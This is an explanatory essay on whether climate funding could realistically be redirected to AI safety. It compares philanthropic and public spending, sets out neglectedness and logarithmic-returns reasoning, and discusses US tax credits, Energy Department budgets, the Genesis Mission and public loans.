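# Whether climate funding could realistically be redirected to AI safety

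## What does it mean to redirect climate money to AI safety?

Climate funding is the money that governments, private investors and donors spend or invest to limit climate change or adapt to it. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as people losing control of them or using them to make biological weapons. It is a far smaller field than AI research as a whole, and it excludes the use of AI for good causes and the effects of AI on jobs. Climate change receives vastly more money than AI safety. Some donors who want to do as much good as possible see that gap as a reason to fund AI safety, which easily leads to the idea that some climate money should be redirected to it.

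In an answer on an online discussion forum, one writer compared roughly $500 billion a year of climate-related financing with $140 million of grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, all from one American funder, Open Philanthropy. The writer put the difference at "around 10,000x" and added that even a reader who thought climate change was a much more pressing problem might agree that AI safety was much more neglected.

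The writer's arithmetic is wrong, since $500 billion divided by $140 million is about 3,600. The $500 billion was also one year's money, while the $140 million was everything Open Philanthropy had ever granted in the area. If those grants had been spread evenly over five years, to pick a round number, they would come to $28 million a year, and the ratio would be close to 18,000. But the writer also compared a single funder with the whole world, and grants with a total that included a great deal of ordinary commercial investment. Both choices make the gap look larger than it is. The gap is still large after these corrections, but it is less obvious what it gives anyone reason to do.

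### Why a spending gap might matter

A problem is neglected, in the sense used here, if it receives few resources, which people take as a sign that more would do much good. The term comes from a framework that compares problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, developed it further with researchers at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines scale as how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. It defines tractability, which it calls solvability, as the fraction of the problem that doubling the present effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars are already devoted to the problem. Combining the three gives an estimate of the good that one more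 dollar or one more year of work would do.

Existing spending affects the estimate because of that doubling. Doubling a field that spends $10 million a year takes another $10 million a year, while doubling one that spends $10 billion takes another $10 billion. If a doubling would solve the same share of two equally large problems, a dollar does about a thousand times as much in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives a popular version of this rule, that if two problems are similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

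The reasoning relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional dollar tends to do less good than the one before. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends its first treatments to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it has to turn to regions with less malaria, where the same sum saves fewer lives.

This is why people who use the framework care much more about the marginal return, meaning the good done by the next dollar, than about the average return. Childhood vaccination shows how much the two can differ. According to 80,000 Hours, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders such as the vaccine alliance Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, so a new donor now has to pay around $3,000 per life saved,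 even through the cheapest programmes still open to donors.

A donor choosing between climate change and AI safety wants to know the marginal return in each, and total spending is only a proxy for that, sometimes a poor one. For example, ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet very few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, as 80,000 Hours points out. 80,000 Hours also accepts that, in general, neglect is a good sign only where other funders are staying away for bad reasons.

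A field can also be so small that returns rise for a while as it grows, because someone first has to set it up. 80,000 Hours suggest that this may happen when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. Their *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and containing them if they don't), so AI safety has probably outgrown this stage.

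### Three questions inside one ratio

People use a figure like "10,000x" to answer at least three different questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether the world divides its spending badly. That question is about whole budgets, and a ratio can't settle it without some view of how much each problem deserves. Someone can consistently think that AI safety gets far too little, that climate change also gets too little, and that the extra money for both should come from somewhere else. Those who track climate finance see no surplus in it. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts global climate finance at about $2.0 trillion in 2024 and the minimum need at $6.2 trillion a year by 2035.

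Another question is whether anyone could move the money. That depends less on how much there is than on who holds it and on what terms. Some of it is restricted money, which a law, contract, charter or donor's instruction ties to one purpose. Some is free to leave climate work but has an obvious next use, which need not be AI safety. For example, a bank that turns down a wind farm will most likely lend to another borrower.

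Money is fungible if it can move from one use to another without loss, and even money already in AI safety is not fully fungible. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of policy groups, whose influence depends partly on who funds them. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones, so the same amount of money achieves less when it comes from a less suitable funder.

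Another question is where one donor's next dollar should go. Nearly everyone who asks this is a marginal donor, someone whose gift is too small to change the overall return on money in either field. Such a donor can take the world's spending as given. The main complication is the offset, the part of a gift's effect that is lost because other funders respond by giving less to the same work.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities, distinguishes between what society should fund and what an individual donor should fund. Its *Is climate change the world's biggest problem?* (2022) treats it as clear that society should spend far more on climate change. It also argues that, given how spending is divided, an individual may do more good by giving to another problem, but warns readers not to take this as a call to cut climate budgets. Both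 fields have changed a good deal since 2022, but the distinction doesn't depend on the figures.

Strictly speaking, "redirecting" climate money means spending on AI safety a sum that would otherwise have paid for climate work. Whether anyone can do this is a separate question from whether AI safety is a better use of the money. A donor who has never given to a climate charity and now gives to AI safety hasn't redirected anything, but may still have made a good choice. Similarly, someone could prove that the world should spend less on solar farms and more on AI safety without knowing how to move any money from one to the other.

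### Who decides over climate money

The $2.0 trillion that Abraham and colleagues count is the total of separate decisions by very different people, and nobody manages it as a single fund. The rough breakdown below sorts it by who makes the decision. The figures for foundations and individual donors come from other sources. *Funding trends 2026* (2026), from ClimateWorks, an organisation that supports climate philanthropy, estimates that the two groups together gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024. In the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Mountford puts the foundations' part at $6 billion. Subtracting that from the ClimateWorks estimate gives the figure for individual donors.

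| Who decides | Climate money, 2024 | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | about $750 billion | public budgets, development banks, state-owned banks and companies |
| Profit-seeking investors | about $900 billion | bank lending and investment, companies' own projects |
| Foundations | about $6 billion | grants, with clean electricity the largest single sector |
| Individuals as donors | about $6–12 billion | gifts to climate causes |
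| Individuals as buyers | about $330 billion | electric cars, solar panels, heat pumps, efficient appliances |

The foundation and donor figures cover mitigation only, that is, work to limit climate change, and leave out adaptation to it.

Individuals appear twice because they make two different kinds of decision. A household may buy an electric car because it needs a car. Such purchases came to $111 billion in 2024, and small-scale solar came to another $87 billion. The same household may also give $200 to a climate charity, and only that decision resembles a choice between causes.

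Most public climate money comes from state-owned banks and state-owned companies, not from aid budgets or grant programmes. These banks and companies invest more than $300 billion, and China accounts for 72% of that.

Philanthropy makes up less than 1% of all climate finance. Comparing all climate finance with AI safety grants therefore mostly means comparing spending on power stations and vehicles with spending on research salaries. 80,000 Hours partly avoids this problem by giving separate figures for climate philanthropy ($6–10 billion) and all climate finance (about $1.6 trillion). The second figure is at least 160 times the first, so how neglected AI safety looks beside climate change depends largely on which figure is used.

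### Who decides over AI safety money

The same kinds of decision-makers fund AI safety, but in very different proportions. The United States, Britain and several other countries have set up government AI safety institutes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that these institutes have struggled to keep staff. The companies building the most advanced AI systems also employ safety researchers. AI safety has no counterpart to the hundreds of billions that households spend on cars and solar panels.

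Philanthropy matters far more in AI safety than in climate work, and it comes from a few large donors. The 2025 entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of who gives what, add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting and a fair amount of guesswork. Coefficient Giving accounts for over two thirds of that, and its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Another of the larger funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives away the money of one man, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. In a field this small, the distinction between foundations and individuals, which is fairly clear in climate giving, almost disappears, and a handful of people could double or halve the field's funding.

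For a donor, the fairest simple comparison is between climate philanthropy and AI safety philanthropy. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to climate in 2023, roughly 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio is far smaller than the forum writer's 10,000 to 1.

Coefficient Giving was appealing for more AI safety donors at the time, so it had some incentive to report a large ratio. But its climate figure is conventional, very close to the $9.3–15.8 billion in ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025), and the ratio looks a little low for its date. It rises to about 25 with ClimateWorks' newer climate estimate, which makes both sides refer to 2024. The AI safety figure is less certain. A ratio of 20 implies that philanthropists gave AI safety between $450 million and $750 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile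 with the bulletin's $550 million for 2025, a year in which the biggest funder roughly doubled its giving. The true ratio for 2024 may have been 30 or more, so "roughly 20" is good enough only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

It is also out of date, because it predates the large sums of AI wealth that began to reach philanthropy in 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Climate giving has also grown, but much more slowly, so the ratio of climate to AI safety philanthropy is now very probably well below 20 to 1.

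## Does the neglectedness argument need the money to be movable?

Only one version of the neglectedness argument needs climate money to be movable. That version is about how to divide all the world's money, and it concludes that some climate money should go to AI safety. The other version is about where an individual donor should give an extra $1,000, and it concludes that the donor should give it to AI safety. The donor could do so even if a law froze every climate budget.

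The framework of scale, solvability and neglectedness suits an individual donor better than someone planning for a whole group. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that researchers sometimes forget this. If a whole research community abandoned its crowded problems, those problems would become neglected. 80,000 Hours likewise advises large groups to look for the best spread of people across issues, not just the single most pressing issue. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) notes that small donors may do the most good by funding only the option they think best, whereas governments and foundations usually spread their spending, partly because of diminishing returns.

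### A simple model of returns

People usually quantify the argument by assuming that the good a field does is *s* × ln(*R*), where *R* is the field's funding and *s* represents the size and solvability of its problem. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good. The marginal return is the slope of this curve, *s*/*R*, which halves whenever funding doubles.

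Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to expect the good done to grow with the logarithm of spending, in research and in other fields that consist of many separate problems. Suppose a field has about equal numbers of problems that cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to solve, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Solving all the $10 million problems then costs ten times as much as solving all the $1 million problems but does about the same amount of good, so each tenfold increase in spending adds a roughly equal benefit.

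The result holds even if funders can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them equally. The easy ones still get solved first, and returns just diminish a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, with 100 problems, doubling the resources cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor is 1.9.

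We can use $12 billion for climate and $0.6 billion for AI safety, which are close to the 2024 philanthropic totals, and set *s* to 1 for both.

| | Climate | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Funding (*R*) | $12 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Marginal return per $1 billion (*s*/*R*) | 0.083 | 1.67 |
| Effect of moving $1 billion from climate to AI safety | −0.09 | +0.98 |

The marginal returns differ by a factor of 20, just as the funding does. Moving $1 billion would gain ln(1.6/0.6), about 0.98, and lose ln(12/11), about 0.09. The ratio is roughly 11 to 1 rather than 20 to 1 because AI safety funding would more than double, lowering its marginal return from 1.67 to 0.63. Someone giving $1 billion therefore has to consider, as a planner would, how the gift changes the marginal return, while someone giving $1,000 can treat that return as fixed.

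If both fields had the same *s*, the planner would keep moving money until each had $6.3 billion. That assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, but nobody has shown it to be right. In general, the planner would divide the money in proportion to *s*. If climate's *s* were 20 times that of AI safety, the present division would already be ideal, and the donor would have no reason to prefer either field.

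Movability matters to the planner in another way, because money can leave climate work without reaching AI safety. Suppose climate work loses $1 billion, only part of it reaches AI safety, and the rest does no good anywhere. In the model, about $55 million, or 5.5% of the total, has to reach AI safety for the world to break even. That is a small share, but a planner who knew only that the money had left climate work couldn't be sure that even that much would arrive. The donor doesn't have this problem, since they choose where their own gift goes.

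### What if all the money moved freely?

Now suppose that every funder wanted the highest marginal return, agreed about *s*, and could move money at no cost. As long as AI safety had a higher marginal return than climate, somebody would shift another million dollars, and this would go on until the two were equal:

*s*(climate) / *R*(climate) = *s*(AI safety) / *R*(AI safety)

Funding would then be proportional to *s*. A field with a twentieth of the money would have a twentieth of the *s*, because its problem was smaller or harder. A donor who looked for neglected fields would do no better than one who picked a funded field at random. A comment under *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post about the shape of return curves, makes the same point about altruists in general. In an efficient market for doing good, people have already taken the best opportunities,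 and the best remaining ones are about equally good.

So low funding is a sign of a high marginal return only if something other than *s* keeps it low. The strength of that sign depends on how closely funders already follow *s*. If they ignore it, a 20-fold funding gap means a 20-fold gap in marginal returns, on average, but if they follow it perfectly, there is no gap in marginal returns. In an intermediate case, *s* might account for a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20) in the funding gap, which would leave a gap of about 4.5-fold in marginal returns.

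A donor who has estimated *s* independently and found it equal for the two fields can count the whole factor of 20 if they know at least as much as other funders. If the others might know something the donor doesn't, their spending is evidence about *s*, and the donor should revise the estimate a little towards the value that spending suggests.

If climate money stays where it is for reasons unrelated to how much good it does, that is bad for a planner who wants to redirect it, but it is part of the reason neglect is informative for a donor. If climate funders could and would switch as soon as AI safety offered a better return, they would close most of the gap before a small donor could act.

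Money can be "stuck" in this sense without any legal restriction, because its owners want to spend it on something else. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) models this case and assumes that money moves freely. Society spends on everything it values until another dollar would buy equal value everywhere, by society's own standards. A donor who cares *K* times as much as society about one of those things should then get about *K* times the usual return by funding it. For example, someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about animal suffering should expect work against it to be about ten times as effective as other spending, all else equal.

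The same reasoning might apply to AI safety, since 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, who would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. But the factor of *K* holds only for projects that society is almost willing to fund, and a project nobody would seriously consider could be arbitrarily bad. The donor should also compare themselves with the least enthusiastic funder who still gives to the field, rather than with the average person. In AI safety, that funder probably already cares a good deal about the future, so *K* may be fairly small. 80,000 Hours presented the argument as research notes and was unsure how much weight to give it.

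Many philanthropists do ignore *s*, because they don't compare causes at all. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), they tend to choose a cause because of familiarity, an emotional connection or a recent event, such as a relative's cancer or an inspiring teacher. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) describes many foundations as giving based on their founders' personal commitments to particular issues, places or institutions. It also discusses the alternative of equalising marginal returns across everything a foundation funds, which is the planner's rule applied to a single budget.

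Coefficient Giving also compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths but gets about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. If deaths measured *s*, another dollar would do about 12 times as much good in tuberculosis research as in cancer research. Deaths are a crude measure, though, because one disease may be much easier to make progress on than the other.

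Lead poisoning is a better example, because people know how to prevent much of it. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet until 2024 philanthropists gave only $10–15 million a year to address it, about a hundredth of what several diseases with similar burdens received. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after a study found lead in turmeric and the authorities acted on it. Funders seem unlikely to have looked carefully at lead and concluded that it wasn't worth the money.

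Coefficient Giving helps donors choose causes, so it has an interest in showing that others choose badly. But the lead example is strong, and it makes it plausible that large funding gaps can persist for bad reasons. It doesn't show how much of the gap between climate and AI safety funding exists for bad reasons, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### How quickly do returns diminish?

Even if funders ignored *s* completely, the factor of 20 would still depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. A more general formula makes the marginal return proportional to 1/*R*^η, where η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish and η = 1 gives the logarithmic model. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used η = 0.375 for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.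 With that value, 20 times the funding lowers the marginal return by a factor of only about three (20^0.375 ≈ 3.1).

How quickly returns diminish depends on the supply of good opportunities. If a field has many projects nearly as good as its best ones, it can absorb a lot of money before returns drop much. At the extreme, returns hardly diminish at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each load costs about as much to haul away as the last. For a problem like that, the value of additional money doesn't depend on how much other people have already spent.

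This is a serious difficulty for any comparison between fields, because two fields can have different values of η. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that under idealised definitions the three factors multiply to give expected value, but doubts that people typically use them that way. Oesterheld expects people to look instead at how much money a field receives or how little society cares about it, because those are easier to judge than what the next dollar would do. It is hard to infer the effect of the next dollar from either, since return curves differ in both scale and shape. *Against neglectedness* makes much the same criticism of 80,000 Hours' framework.

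AI safety is mostly research, where the assumption of logarithmic returns has some theoretical support. Climate philanthropy pays for a wider mix of work, and returns on some of it may diminish more slowly, as they do for hauling rubbish. If so, climate returns have fallen less than the logarithmic model implies, and the true gap is smaller than a factor of 20.

Donny Feng points out that one justification for diminishing returns is that people are rational and use up the most productive opportunities first. This is in slight tension with the neglectedness argument, because a defender who relies on it has to believe that funders choose well within a field but badly between fields. That could be true, since the staff of a climate foundation regularly compare climate projects but may never compare one with an AI project. The defender may also not need this justification, because in Cotton-Barratt's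 model returns diminish even when funders choose blindly.

### Can a field be too neglected?

The logarithmic model fails for a field with no funding. As *R* approaches zero, *s*/*R* grows without limit, so under the model the first dollar would do infinite good, but in reality it often does almost nothing.

saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to this view after looking into some extremely obscure animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents that people feed to pet snakes. At first their obscurity seemed to be an advantage. But whoever starts work on such a problem has to build up the knowledge from scratch, probably in a new organisation where everyone is a beginner and nobody can mentor them, and then has to interest supporters in something they have never heard of. Someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline can just give money to people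 who already know how to run one.

One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but dropped it because they couldn't find a single organisation to fund. Another pointed out that when COVID-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. In such cases returns rise before they fall, and the curve is S-shaped.

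Defenders of the framework mostly accept this but reply that it rarely matters. saulius calls set-up costs "only a minor argument" against new causes, because early work also shows whether a cause is promising, and that information can be worth more than them. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. One commenter on saulius's post argued that set-up costs belong under solvability, since they mean that a given percentage increase in resources solves less of the problem. saulius agreed that the formula stays true by definition, but found it confusing to use for very new causes and thought it easier to ask what the money would achieve.

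Coefficient Giving has found that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can be especially effective. The size of the gift probably explains much of this apparent contradiction. Its lead-exposure fund spent $42 million in its first year, about three times what philanthropists had been giving to the problem annually. That is enough to pay for a good deal of setup work, which a donor with $500 can't do.

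People paid these set-up costs for AI safety as a whole some time ago. In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill already counted the field's existing infrastructure as a point in its favour. A small donor might still face set-up costs in a new area of the field, for example by backing the first group to work on a question.

AI safety could also face increasing returns late in the work. *Against neglectedness* objects that the framework doesn't work where progress does little good until the solution is complete. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere helps a little, but half a method for controlling a very powerful AI system might be worth almost nothing.

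The best reply is that nobody knows how much money a complete solution needs. Suppose the total is equally likely to be $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, or $100 billion to $1 trillion. There are about ten doublings between $1 billion and $1 trillion, so each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance that the money is enough. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the problem is all-or-nothing. The logarithm here comes from ignorance, as a commenter on the tractability post said of the model in general, and anyone who learns more about the problem should drop it.

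### Is AI safety neglected for good reasons?

A field may also get little money because funders have looked at it and found that they can't do much. In another example from the same discussion, a clever way to reduce air pollution in China is of little use to foreign donors if rules on foreign funding stop them from paying for it. From the outside, such a field looks just like one that funders have overlooked.

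80,000 Hours' main reply is that society's ways of doing good are far from efficient, so problems are often neglected for bad reasons. It suggests asking whether there is any reason to expect markets, governments or other altruists not to solve the problem, and whether the field is new. AI safety does fairly well on these tests. The field is young, and most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who never pay for it, many of them not yet born. But AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems controllable, so they will do some of the safety work themselves.

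Another reply is that solvability varies only within limits. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* starts from a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance, and few problems that are solvable in theory seem that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved with the next doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a 100-fold range of tractability.

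This is reassuring if one field is 10,000 times as neglected as another, but much less so if the gap is 20-fold, because a difference in tractability well inside the range could cancel it. The post makes exceptions for problems that nobody has any idea how to attack. One commenter suggested that AI safety might be one of them, citing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group, which saw no promising approach to the core of the problem.

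Some AI safety work might do harm. Another commenter quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the interventions he looked into were as likely to be net negative as net positive. A low *R* is no reason to fund a project whose *s* might be below zero. But Muehlhauser was describing all the projects he examined, and a grantmaker's job is to pick the better ones. His remark is mainly a reason for small donors not to choose AI projects on neglectedness alone.

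The recent growth in funding is some evidence about why AI safety received so little before. Few funders know the field better than Coefficient Giving, and its roughly sixfold increase since 2024 suggests that it didn't consider the 2024 level permanently right. Part of the earlier neglect may have been delay. The value of *s* may also have risen, because AI systems have become much more capable and researchers can now study dangerous behaviour directly. In that case, the low funding of earlier years may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

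## Could government and private climate money be moved?

Governments and profit-seeking investors control most climate funding, so any very large shift to AI safety would have to involve them. Both sometimes take money out of climate work. Since the start of 2025, the United States has ended or restricted many of its clean-energy tax credits, Britain has decided to shrink the aid budget that pays for its climate help to poorer countries, and venture capitalists have put less into energy start-ups. But the United States used its savings for tax cuts and Britain used its savings for defence, and none of the money seems to have gone to AI safety.

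Government and private climate money would be hard to redirect to AI safety, partly because politicians and investors have other priorities and partly because much of the money doesn't exist in a form that anyone could transfer.

### Tax credits

A tax credit lets people pay less tax if they do a particular thing. Until the end of September 2025, an American who bought a new electric car could take up to $7,500 off their tax bill. The government didn't set money aside for each car. If the buyer chose a petrol car instead, the Treasury collected the usual tax. To move money from a credit like this to AI safety, Congress would have to end the credit and separately vote to spend the extra tax revenue on AI safety, which would compete with everything else Congress might want to fund.

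Nobody sets the total in advance either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), 487,990 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, at an average of $6,709 each. That comes to about $3.3 billion, and it would have been about $6.6 billion if twice as many people had bought eligible cars.

Any estimate of the savings from ending a credit is therefore a forecast of what people would otherwise have done. In May 2023, Congress's tax forecasters estimated that abolishing one credit for investment in clean electricity would save $90.5 billion over 2026–2033. In July 2025, they estimated that restricting it would save $136.7 billion over the same years. A restriction can't save more than abolition, so the difference must come from changes in the forecasters' data, methods or assumptions.

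A few tax credits do have a fixed budget. Congress set aside $10 billion for a credit for factories that make clean-energy parts, process critical minerals or cut their own emissions, and officials chose which firms would get it. But they had awarded all of it by January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service notes that if a firm now loses its credit for breaking the rules, the government can't give the money to another firm.

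Congress made its big cuts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. These are the largest projected savings:

| Credit | Projected saving |
|---|---|
| Investment in clean electricity | $136.7 billion |
| Electric vehicles for businesses | $104.5 billion |
| New electric cars for individuals | $77.8 billion |
| Home solar panels and similar equipment | $77.4 billion |
| Manufacturing of clean-energy parts | $48.8 billion |
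| Home energy efficiency | $21.2 billion |

The first and fifth figures run to 2033, and the others to 2034. The vehicle and home figures come from the second part of the brief, where the Congressional Research Service also describes a few changes that cost the government money. For example, Congress extended a credit for cleaner fuels. That extension and a smaller change for biodiesel will together cost $25.7 billion. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* puts the net gain from all the energy changes at about $499 billion over 2025–2034.

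That is hundreds of times what philanthropists give to AI safety in a year, but Congress had already used it to help pay for the rest of the law. The law's main purpose was to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent. It also ended taxes on tips and overtime pay and raised spending on border security, as American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) describes. Even with the energy savings, the law will add $3.4 trillion to deficits over the decade, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *CBO’s Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025). Without them, it would have added about $3.9 trillion. The savings reduce how much the government must borrow to pay for the tax cuts, so there is nothing left over to redirect.

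The law did give the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data and build AI models for science. ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* says this includes early work on "self-improving" models. According to the section's text, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program*, the money comes from the Treasury's general funds and isn't linked to the energy credits. The amount is equal to 0.03% of the savings from those credits. It also pays for AI capability, and self-improvement is one of the capabilities that worry AI safety researchers most.

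The credits had themselves won out over other uses of public money. Congress created or expanded them in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Trembath's *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things* points out that the law left out the child tax credit many Democrats had wanted. Trembath thought Bill Gates's decision to withdraw from climate grants was defensible, even though it lost the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Trembath works, a large grant. The 2022 law is a fair example of climate competing with another cause within one bill, but both causes had large groups of legislators behind them. AI safety had no comparable support in 2022 or 2025.

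### Annual budgets and the Genesis Mission

Money that a legislature grants to a government department each year is easier to move, because it exists before anyone claims it. Once the department has signed a contract or awarded a grant, it generally owes the money to the recipient. The money not yet committed, called the unobligated balance, is probably the most movable climate money any government has.

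Officials still can't spend it as they like. A department may shift money between its own programmes, within limits. The Department of Energy's *General Provisions FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes requiring the department to give Congress 30 days' notice before changing a programme's funding by more than $25 million or 25%, whichever is less. Moving money to a different department, or to a purpose that Congress has never approved, generally takes a new law.

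The Trump administration proposed something similar in its 2027 budget request. Congress had set aside money in 2021 for regional hydrogen hubs, clusters of companies that would make and use low-carbon hydrogen, and much of it was still unspent. The administration asked to use $1.2 billion of this money for a new Office of AI and Quantum. According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the $1.2 billion would have gone mainly to three AI supercomputers (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) and the buildings and staff needed to run them.

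AI was a small part of the plan for the unspent money. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) describes a further transfer of $3.5 billion to keep power stations open and build or upgrade others, including ones that burn coal and gas. The administration also wanted to cancel $15.2 billion, most of it meant for renewable energy, carbon capture, and electric vehicles and batteries. Of the total of about $19.9 billion, 6% would have gone to AI and 18% to power stations. The other 76% would not have been redirected to anything, because cancelling an appropriation only reduces government spending.

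Congress didn't agree to the transfer. The House Appropriations Committee left both the AI and the power station money out of its bill. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft from November would give three existing offices about $468 million in total for related AI work. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and the stopgap law that funds the department expires on 11 December 2026.

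The House committee agreed with the administration that research on wind, solar and hydrogen should get nothing in 2027, down from $480 million in 2026, so it wasn't trying to protect climate spending. Legislators who are willing to cut climate programmes may still refuse to let the president choose what replaces them. Congress can also protect programmes the president wants to end. In the previous year's budget, it largely refused to abolish clean-energy programmes, as the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* recounts, although it cut solar by 31% and wind by 27%.

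The $1.2 billion would have supported the Genesis Mission, a programme the White House launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It is probably the clearest case of an energy department turning towards AI, and nearly all of its spending goes to AI capability. The first large awards, worth over $320 million, went to a shared computing platform, self-improving models for science, automated laboratories, and better datasets and models (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). By October 2026 the programme had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Federal agencies together have committed more than $5 billion to it (Dahlkamp, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, 2026).

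Not all of this is former climate money. Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* traces most of the Energy Department's early awards to its ordinary yearly budget, especially that of its Office of Science, which funds physics, chemistry and computing as well as climate research. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) notes that Darío Gil, who runs the programme, has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

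The administration came closest to a direct swap in climate science. It proposed cutting the budget of the division that does biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million. Funding for the division's computer modelling of the Earth's climate and environment would fall 76%, and the remaining work would focus on using AI and taking part in the Genesis Mission. The House committee also disagreed with this cut and recommended $800 million for the division.

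The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists all the department's AI spending by office, and none of the lines is for AI safety research. The totals are $769 million for 2025, $889 million for 2026 and a requested $1.97 billion for 2027. Without the hydrogen money, the 2027 request would have been $769 million, less than in 2026.

Some of the department's AI work comes close to AI safety. The department funds methods for checking whether AI systems perform as claimed, which scientists need to trust the results. It also runs a testbed for AI security in the energy sector, although the AI budget of the office in charge would fall from $25.5 million to $17.8 million. The best candidate is a project at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, which assesses how far AI could advance an adversary's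 nuclear capability. That fits the definition of AI safety used here because it is about stopping people from using AI to cause a catastrophe. The document gives no separate figure for the project, but all AI work in its parent nonproliferation programme would get $52.4 million, much of it for detecting foreign weapons programmes. The project also didn't depend on hydrogen money.

So even if Congress had approved the transfer, climate money would have gone to AI supercomputers. When a government moves money "from energy to AI," advocates should check what kind of AI work it will fund, because some of that work could increase the risks that AI safety researchers are trying to reduce.

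### Loans

A large part of public climate finance consists of loans, which are even harder to turn into research grants. A state-owned bank that lends $100 million to a solar farm expects to get the money back with interest, and can then lend it again. If it gave the money to an AI safety institute instead, the bank would not get it back, and doing this regularly would use up its capital.

The public gives the solar farm only the difference between the bank's terms and an ordinary lender's. If the bank charges 4% where others would charge 6%, this is worth about $2 million a year at first, and less as the farm repays. Some governments account for loans this way. In the United States, Congress sets aside only the expected cost of a government loan. If officials expect to lose 5% of a $1 billion loan, Congress must appropriate $50 million, and cancelling the loan frees $50 million rather than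 $1 billion.

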